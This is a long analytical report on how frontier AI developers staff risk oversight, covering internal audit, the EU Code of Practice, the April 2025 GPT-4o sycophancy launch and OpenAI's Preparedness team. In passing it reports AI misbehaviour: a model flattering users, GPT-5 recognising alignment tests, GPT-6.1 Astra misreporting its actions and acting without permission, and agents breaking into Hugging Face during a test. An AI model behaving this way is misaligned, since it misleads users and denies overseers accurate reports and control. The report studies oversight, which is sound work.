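Following the advice creates a different problem, because the second line is then supposed to advise researchers on evaluating dangerous capabilities while the best evaluators stay in the first line. A developer could move people instead of duties by transferring a safety researcher to the risk team, where the researcher would have a new manager and stop building safeguards. This fits Schuett's suggestion of training AI experts in risk management, but the safety team loses a researcher, and the researcher's knowledge starts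 to go out of date.

### Which reviews need an AI specialist

A risk team can do some of its work without AI researchers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates the reviews that need scarce AI specialists from those that existing auditors could do. The paper covers internal audit, which is the third line, but the second line has to examine much the same things.

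In model-level reviews, reviewers check whether a capability evaluation reflects what the model can do, or whether a filter holds up against a determined attacker. These reviews require AI safety specialists, testing infrastructure and secure access to the model. Their findings also go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

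System-level reviews examine the controls around the model, such as who can copy its weights and whether monitoring detects misuse. Experienced IT and security auditors can do much of this with methods they already use. For example, an auditor could compare the list of people who can open an unreleased model's weights with the list of people who are allowed to. Gomez and colleagues point out that such a review can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

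Governance-level reviews cover who makes decisions, what information they have and who can overrule them. Auditors mostly need interviews and documents for this. For example, they could check whether the executive who approved the last release had received the evaluation report beforehand. These reviews are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but a company can do well on them while its technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax. It had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but in 2017 attackers got in through known vulnerabilities that it had not patched.

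A risk department with no researchers could therefore do much of the system-level and governance-level work. But judging the results often depends on the model-level work, because it requires knowing what the model can do. For example, monitoring that stops 95% of misuse may be adequate if the remaining 5% produces convincing spam, but not if it produces instructions for making a pathogen.

### Inside leadership with outside specialists

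Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing internal audit and find that a mixed one, which they call co-sourcing, is the most flexible. Under co-sourcing, the company employs its own chief audit executive, who plans the reviews and reports to the board, and brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. An all-employee team knows the company well, but outsiders may not trust its findings. A fully outsourced team looks more independent, but it knows less about the company's systems, and the company has to send it sensitive material. It may also want to sell the company other services.

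Co-sourcing also has drawbacks. Insiders and outsiders can duplicate work or lose track of who should follow up a finding, and the company has to build secure ways to share information. Stolen weights or detailed test results could help someone cause the harm the review is meant to prevent. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that a company could restrict its most sensitive material to its own auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone. Outside specialists would then work from validated answers or checklists.

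This protects the material, but it can limit access to someone who can't judge the evidence and exclude the person who could. In the invented network test, a checklist with "elicitation was thorough" ticked would have hidden the refusals and crashes that lowered the score.

Developers can give reviewers more than a checklist but less than full access. Specialists can have access for a limited time, or work in a clean room, a closed environment where the company monitors what they look at. Gomez and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception and received time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. Experts can also do useful reviews from documents alone. METR, another evaluation organisation, made recommendations on OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could retrain an openly released model to be dangerous. It worked from documentation,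 without access to the model's weights, and might still have found more than a generalist would have with every log file.

Gomez and colleagues want auditors who cannot get the access they need to give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The second line could easily do the same. If a risk officer writes "we could not check the elicitation", the board at least knows not to treat the result as checked.

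The second line could borrow specialists in the same way, but it would have less time, because it has to object before the launch, while auditors can examine a release afterwards. Gomez and colleagues put a rapid audit review at six to eight weeks and the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a review would take up roughly 40% to 50% of that interval. A risk team therefore needs specialists who already have security clearance and know the company's systems, because it will not have time to find them once a dispute begins.

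It would also have more trouble keeping those specialists independent. Since the second line is part of management, a specialist working for the risk team may depend on management for the next contract. The board's risk committee could reduce this pressure by approving which specialists the company hires and drops.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into rules. Its AI Act requires companies to manage the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

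That chapter's rules on risk staff are in Commitment 8, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The measure names four responsibilities and describes an acceptable way to assign them:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
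|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as research, with parts delegated to managers below them |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research, product development or other core business that may create the risk |
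| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit or an equivalent, and by outside reviewers as appropriate |

This is the three lines model with a board above the three lines. Companies that follow the whole arrangement are presumed to comply. Others can presumably argue for a different structure, since the measure lets companies assign the responsibilities as suits them. Small and medium-sized companies have simpler options.

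The head of research therefore cannot also serve as chief risk officer under this arrangement, but Commitment 8 does not give the risk officer a veto over training or release.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power to everyone with one of these responsibilities. These resources must be appropriate to the risks, but the measure sets no qualifications for staff, so a risk officer could have a generous budget and a team in which nobody has ever tested a model.

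Under Measure 8.3, companies must promote a healthy risk culture, in which people take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. Examples include letting staff challenge decisions, giving those who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives, and not retaliating against people who report dangers to the authorities.

The detailed competence requirements are in an appendix and apply to the teams that run model evaluations. These teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Teams must also have enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They must have engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower a model's score,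 which might have caught the error in the invented network test.

Inside the company, the testers must be competent and the risk executive must be separate from research, but nobody has to be both. Companies must normally use outside evaluators as well, and the appendix requires these evaluators to be both. One exception is when a company searches early and still cannot find anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

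A company could close much of this gap by putting its evaluation team under the chief risk officer. The Code appears to allow this, because the risk executive's role includes conducting risk assessments. The second line would then have people who meet the appendix's standard, although someone else would need to check their tests. The Code also appears to allow a much weaker arrangement, where the evaluators stay in the research department and the chief risk officer only reads their reports.

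### How regulators are applying it

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No penalty over Commitment 8 appears to have followed by early December.

Companies must describe in their safety frameworks how they have divided responsibility for risk, so regulators can easily check whether the right posts exist. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model for companies to adapt, is based mainly on the Code and includes a section on responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

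Companies evidently still needed help with the details more than a year after the Code came out. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarifying. It interprets the measure through its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. It covers resources and culture in less depth, although these may matter more to whether a risk officer can follow the research.

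Regulators also have to find scarce experts. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, cited the UK's AI Security Institute as an example. The institute had recruited technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying unusually well for government, hiring quickly and approaching candidates directly. This suggests that people with frontier research expertise will sometimes leave a developer to review its work if the offer is good enough.

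### How one rating scheme defines challenge

Outside groups also rate companies on their risk staff. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Six of these come under "advisory and challenge". A company should have:

- an executive risk officer with enough staff, who makes sure the risk management process works but does not own the risks
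- a committee with risk expertise that meets regularly and advises management
- a system for tracking risks over time
- people with risk expertise who can challenge management's decisions
- regular risk reports to senior management and the board
- a central team that coordinates risk management

Stelling and colleagues ask for "risk expertise" rather than research expertise in their fourth criterion, so a former bank risk officer who could not interpret a capability evaluation might satisfy it. They set a stricter standard for teams that search for unknown risks before release. A company should explain what expertise that work requires and why its team has it. They could ask the same about the people who challenge management.

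Hiring staff who are better at challenging management would still add little to a company's overall score. The criterion on this is one of six equally weighted criteria in a category worth 20% of the governance score, which is 25% of the overall score, so it accounts for about 0.8% of the total. The ratings also reflect what companies have written down, which Stelling and colleagues caution may differ from what the companies do.

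### Choosing between expertise and independence

The best argument for putting expertise first is that a company can reduce an expert's conflicts of interest through organizational changes, but those changes cannot make a generalist an expert. The company can give a researcher a new manager, stop tying their bonus to the release and protect them from dismissal. None of these measures would help a compliance officer see that a test was too easy. Formal authority did not solve this problem for NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident.

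The best argument for independence is that reviewers only add something when they find what the developers missed. A colleague who learned the job in the same team may well miss the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 serious flaws remain after a research team has checked its own work. Twenty are ordinary slips, and ten come from an assumption the whole team shares, such as that no attacker will retrain the model. The reviewers might do as follows:

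| Reviewer | Slips found (of 20) | Flaws from the shared assumption found (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague from the same team | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Generalist | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Researcher from elsewhere | 14 | 5 | 19 |

The colleague misses every flaw that comes from the shared assumption but still finds far more flaws than the generalist. If the two review the work separately, together they find about 19 flaws, as many as the researcher from elsewhere. Independence is therefore a good reason to bring in an outside expert or add a generalist, but a poor reason to replace the colleague with a generalist.

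That changes if the colleague keeps quiet about flaws. Colleagues may own shares in the company or want to avoid embarrassing their friends, and they are better than generalists at thinking of technical reasons to dismiss a bad result. In this example, a generalist who reports everything does better once the colleague withholds more than five in eight of the flaws they find. A company with a culture that bad would probably ignore the generalist too.

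The right balance between expertise and independence also depends on what is under review. To check whether an evaluation underestimates a model, a company should choose the most skilled reviewer it can find and then manage any conflicts of interest. To check whether an executive approved a release before reading the results, it should prefer a lawyer or an auditor from outside the research department. Little of that work requires knowledge of AI, and a researcher who hopes to work for that executive again would have a conflict of interest.

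Companies that move researchers into risk roles also have to decide how soon those researchers can start reviewing. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors drawn from technical teams may check controls they recently helped design, and recommend a cooling-off period. But a researcher who waits a year would miss about three major releases at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, and could return with outdated knowledge. A company could instead bar researchers only from reviewing projects they worked on, as the NASA Engineering and Safety Center did. They could then review other projects immediately, while they still remembered how tests tend to go wrong.

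## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: testers' doubts against favourable measurements

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the measurements looked good, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

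OpenAI explained the mistake twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, did not mention any internal doubts. Three days later, the company disclosed these doubts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### How the update passed review

The fault arose in post-training, when developers shape how a model behaves. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

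Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI then ran safety tests on the model, as well as offline tests, which use prepared prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Internal experts talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

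The offline tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back each day, a measure that mattered to the product team. But some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

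The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

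### Six questions for a reviewer without research expertise

The testers who had doubts were first-line staff checking their colleagues' work, not a formal second line. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team ran the vibe check and had helped give ChatGPT its warm tone. The team had roughly 14 researchers when OpenAI moved it into the larger Post Training group that summer, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The testers were competent enough to notice the fault and willing to mention it, but they had too little influence to stop the launch.

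A separate risk department might not have done any better. A generalist who had to choose between a successful user trial and a feeling that the model was slightly off would probably have trusted the trial, because it looks more objective. But a generalist can also examine how the company made its decision, and could have asked six questions without any research experience:

1. Did anyone measure the risks the company already knew about?
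2. Who could block the launch?
3. Did the company write its launch rule before it saw the results?
4. Did objections get a written answer?
5. What evidence would have changed the decision?
6. Had the company met the conditions it set at earlier launches?

The first question would have been the most useful in April 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. A reviewer could have found this gap by comparing the Model Spec with the list of tests. They could also have looked at competitors, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

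The tests that could block the launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to block launches. Testers who disliked the model's personality could object, but apparently could not stop the launch. OpenAI did not say who made the final decision.

OpenAI also described no rule for resolving disagreements between testers and user data, and seems to have decided which to follow after seeing both. A rule written in advance might still have favoured the user data, but someone would have had to defend it before knowing which model it would let through.

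OpenAI doesn't mention a written answer to the testers in either of its accounts, and it is now hard to establish what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account and the employees' account could both be true if the discussion never reached the people deciding on the launch. Written records can also matter later, as when 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy in June 2026 (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026).

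Writing an answer might also have exposed a weakness in the user trial. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, how often users give a thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained this model to get more of them. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked, but not whether it was a good idea. Back-testing on fresh data helps bank validators avoid a similar problem. A generalist could understand the weakness in the trial once someone had explained the training, but might not have noticed it alone.

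Asking what evidence would have changed the decision could have led to a better test. Suppose OpenAI had agreed to delay the launch if the testers could show that the model had become more flattering. They could have written 50 prompts containing bad ideas and given them to both the old and new versions. If the old version praised 10 ideas and the new one praised 30, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. The work might have taken a day, and executives would have had a measurement to weigh against the user trial.

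OpenAI has not described any conditions attached to earlier updates, but it had an unresolved warning. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into the messages. Before approving another change to the model's personality, a reviewer could have asked what the staff had found.

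### Missing tests and bad tests

These questions would probably have revealed that OpenAI had no sycophancy test for launches. They are much less useful once a test exists, because a reviewer then has to judge whether the test is any good.

OpenAI published its first results from such a test in its *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. A generalist would reasonably conclude that OpenAI was now measuring the risk and that the risk had fallen.

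However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If OpenAI scored the test similarly, the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the scoring method detects as flattery. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that subtler flattery is a big improvement in the short term, but worries that targeting the behaviour directly will eventually make flattery harder for users to notice. To tell whether this had happened, a reviewer would need to understand the scoring and read many of the answers that passed.

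The test also used a fixed set of messages, so it could not show how flattery builds up as a user responds to the model. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) notes that most sycophancy evaluations use single questions and answers, unlike the long conversations people have with chatbots. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found more harmful sycophancy when a model had to reconsider and refine its answers over several steps than when it answered once.

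*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 14% of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that it was in an alignment test. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in these tests than it would in ordinary use.

A fluent researcher could therefore answer all six questions well and still be wrong. For example, a research lead might tell the risk team that a sycophancy test exists, that the head of safety can block the launch, and that her team set the pass mark at 0.06 a month ago. She might add that her team has answered every tester in writing, would have delayed the launch if the model had scored 0.07 instead of 0.05, and has finished the fixes it promised last time. All of this may be true, but the model would still pass if the flattery only appears after twenty messages and the test stops after one. The risk team would be in much the same position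 as the reviewer of the invented 12% break-in rate.

Some of the knowledge needed to spot a bad test has little to do with AI research. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. A clinician may recognise a reply that feeds a delusion more easily than a machine learning researcher. A risk department could hire clinicians without competing with the research team for staff.

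### Whether a tester's impression should stop a launch

There is a reasonable case for what OpenAI did. Testers are few, and they may dislike a change because they are used to the old model. A comment that the model feels "slightly off" is also hard to act on. The users in the trial preferred the new version, and a company that lets its staff's taste overrule its customers' may withhold products people want. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old model's personality, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The April update was also easy to reverse, whereas withdrawing a model that had helped someone make a pathogen would not undo the harm.

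Hindsight can also make the testers seem more reliable than they were. Suppose a company launches 20 updates and two have a serious fault. The testers doubt both of these and six of the 18 sound ones. Blocking every update they doubted would be wrong six times out of eight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight their doubts about this one deserved.

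The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the vibe checks on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests. He seems right in this case, because the user data could not show whether the testers' concern was justified. An A/B test mostly measures average reactions, and a model can please most people while harming a few. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, so even if the update made all of them worse, the average rating would barely change.

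A company could take testers seriously without giving them a veto by responding to each doubt with a short, targeted test. In the example with 20 updates, spending two days on each of the eight doubts would take 16 days in total and give the company a good chance of catching both faulty updates.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It did not name who would make the decision when testers' doubts conflicted with the measurements.

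The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it. By then OpenAI had been able to measure the problem for at least six months, but many customers wanted the model.

OpenAI's measurements conflicted again in August 2026, when it updated ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that one of the new models did significantly worse on simulated conversations about self-harm. On this deliberately difficult test, the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI launched the model anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. The paper has no section on sycophancy, but it does cover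 emotional reliance.

This was still better than the GPT-4o launch, because OpenAI published the unfavourable result and used its user trial to look for the harm itself instead of asking whether people liked the model. The company also promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had contained the same promise, word for word, three months earlier. A reviewer with no research background could have asked what the first investigation had found.

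The best sign that the May 2025 promise changed something came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In early 2025, OpenAI's deception tests had rarely been a reason to block a launch. The Astra decision does not show what OpenAI would do if a model scored well but testers still thought something was wrong, and the company does not appear to have reported blocking a launch over such doubts.

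## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the movement of its leaders into research

The testers who doubted the April 2025 update knew the model well but had little say in the launch. OpenAI's Preparedness team, announced in October 2023, had both expertise and a formal role in reviewing launches. It tested whether new models could help cause a catastrophe and reported the results to the company's leaders. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a machine learning professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By August 2026, all three people who had led the team had reportedly moved to other work inside OpenAI, and the company was disputing a report that the team no longer existed.

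### What the team did and who could overrule it

OpenAI (2023) set out the team's duties that December in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The team designed and ran capability evaluations in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction, and a model's ability to act without human direction. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each area, before and after safeguards, and sent a monthly report to leadership and the board. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards, and to stop developing any model that still scored critical.

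The team's work required frontier research expertise. OpenAI wanted the team to test the most dangerous version of each model it knew how to make, including versions trained for a particular kind of misuse. The team also had to forecast when models would reach the next risk level and look for dangers nobody had listed yet.

The Preparedness team sent its findings to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of staff from across the company, which judged the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then made the decision. Leadership also appointed the SAG's members and chair, and could act without consulting it; in OpenAI's words, the SAG could not "filibuster". Only the board could reverse leadership's decision.

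Suppose the team rated a model's biological weapons risk as high, the SAG agreed, and the chief executive thought medium was a fairer rating. The board would receive the papers, but the model would be released unless the directors overruled the chief executive on a technical question, using evidence that most of them probably could not judge.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept this order, in which the SAG recommends, leadership approves or rejects, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. It spelled out more of the SAG's duties, such as approving the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen and deciding whether a model needs deeper tests. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. But the framework no longer assigned duties to the Preparedness team by name in its rules for testing models and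 reviewing the results.

The 2025 text also left OpenAI more discretion. In 2023 the company said that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Two years later it promised outside testing only when it judged that a release warranted it and that it was feasible. It also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for dropping the promise to test specially trained versions, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's AI newsletter. Reviewers have less influence when tests are optional, because leadership can decline them without breaking a rule.

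### A week to test GPT-4o

The framework was five months old when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the Preparedness team's tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI may have been right that the tests were adequate. It rated GPT-4o medium overall, which allowed a release under the framework, and no catastrophe followed. But the week of testing was about a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice later treated as appropriate for most evaluations. A compliance officer could have noticed the short schedule and asked who set it, but only an experienced tester could have said what the team would have tried with another three weeks and whether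 any of it was likely to change the rating.

The dispute came up again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not "very fair". OpenAI argued in its new framework that frequent releases require automated tests, backed by occasional deeper studies. This approach makes sense for dangers that already have a test, but it helps less with the unlisted dangers that the team was also supposed to find.

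### Three heads in 33 months

OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, without a public announcement. The Information reported that this happened days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company, so the letter cannot have prompted the move. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still work on AI safety in the new post. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who "was empowered at all". If that is right, the team lost influence as well as skill when he moved.

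Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, and Tejal Patwardhan managed it day to day. In the spring of 2025 Candela stepped down to become what he called an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had become a manager in 2009 and had grown more and more disconnected from hands-on work. OpenAI told Obsolete that Candela had helped prepare the new framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity. Candela later ran OpenAI's recruiting.

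OpenAI did not replace Candela at first. A spokesperson said the company had put all governance of these risks under the SAG, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread the preparedness work across several teams. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, and Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. Two months later it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. By August, Scandinaro had reportedly moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

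Madry led the team for about nine months, Candela for about eight and Scandinaro for about six, with a gap of roughly ten months before Scandinaro arrived. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major release every 110 days, so a head who stayed for the average time would have overseen two releases. The second would have been that head's first chance to check whether the forecasts made at the previous release had come true. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center limits some senior posts to two years, which is still three times as long as the average head of Preparedness stayed.

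### Reassignments, recruits and departures

The moves of OpenAI's safety leaders had different effects on the company's supply of reviewers. The company loses a leader's knowledge when they join a rival, but it may still be able to get their help if they only change teams.

| Person | Date | Move | Type | Was the new job safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | July 2024 | Preparedness to reasoning research | Reassignment | Partly, according to OpenAI |
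| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | OpenAI safety lead to Thinking Machines Lab | Departure | Unclear |
| Candela | Spring 2025 | Preparedness to healthcare applications | Reassignment | No |
| Scandinaro | February 2026 | Anthropic to Preparedness | Hired from a rival | Yes |
| Agarwal | July 2026 | Left OpenAI | Departure | Not known |
| Johannes Heidecke | July 2026 | Left as head of safety systems | Departure | Not known |
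| Weng | July 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab to research on self-improving AI | Return | OpenAI did not describe it as such |
| Scandinaro | Summer 2026 | Preparedness to the implications of self-improving AI | Reassignment | Apparently |

The three heads of Preparedness who left the role all moved to other jobs within OpenAI rather than to a competitor, and OpenAI hired one head from a competitor. Competitors did hire other safety leaders from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI smarter than people, and John Schulman, who had led alignment work, both joined Anthropic in 2024. Both continued to work on alignment there, so the field kept the expertise that OpenAI lost.

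Weng's return is harder to classify. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she left the start-up because stress and illness had pushed her past the limits of her health. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. The 2025 framework lists AI self-improvement among the three dangers that OpenAI tracks most closely. A former head of safety was thus joining research that a Preparedness team would need to monitor, while the team's latest head was reportedly moving to study the implications of that research. The two may end up checking each other's work or collaborating on one project.

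Demand for people who understand this subject is unlikely to fall soon. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday in mid-August, and the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Other safety groups at OpenAI also shrank or closed. Fortune (2024) reported that, by former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI remained by August 2024. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024 and the AGI readiness team that October. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports a third closure in early 2026, when OpenAI moved the group's seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left the company in July.

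### The 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo obtained by Zeff, a reporter at Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

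The change may have been smaller than it looked. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* cites a spring article in The Information reporting that safety already answered to Chen, the research chief. If so, the July memo only moved safety one level further down. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the July change as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

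The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the company disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a statement Constantin (2026) added to the top of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson said that strong research leaders covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

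The two sides disagree less about the facts than about the word "disbanded". Both describe senior staff who each handle one subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In April 2025, OpenAI had also described its preparedness work as spread over several teams, and it then spent months looking for someone to lead that work. One could settle whether a team still exists by asking who now compares the risks with one another, who has a budget for that, and whose name goes on the report to the board. Jain is the obvious candidate for all three roles, but also runs the rest of safety systems.

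### The case for putting safety inside research

OpenAI argues that people who work on safety should help build the model rather than inspect it at the end. Chen told Wired that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

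This is a good argument, partly because many faults are much quicker to fix early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research managers will accept a delay of up to ten days to fix a safety flaw. If a safety researcher on the training team notices a badly chosen reward in the second week, the team can replace it in three days. If a separate reviewer finds the same flaw in the finished model, fixing it would take 30 days of retraining, and the managers would refuse. The researcher on the team can get the flaw fixed without any special authority. The 2025 GPT-4o update had a fault of this type, a new reward signal that encouraged flattery.

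Placing risk work inside research also narrows the gaps in information and expertise that hold back a risk department. Embedded researchers see the raw results without having to ask for them, and their knowledge stays current because they use it every day. A specialist in pathogens will probably judge a biological evaluation better than a head of Preparedness who must follow biology, hacking and self-improvement at once. The US Navy's reactor programme also made its engineers responsible for safety.

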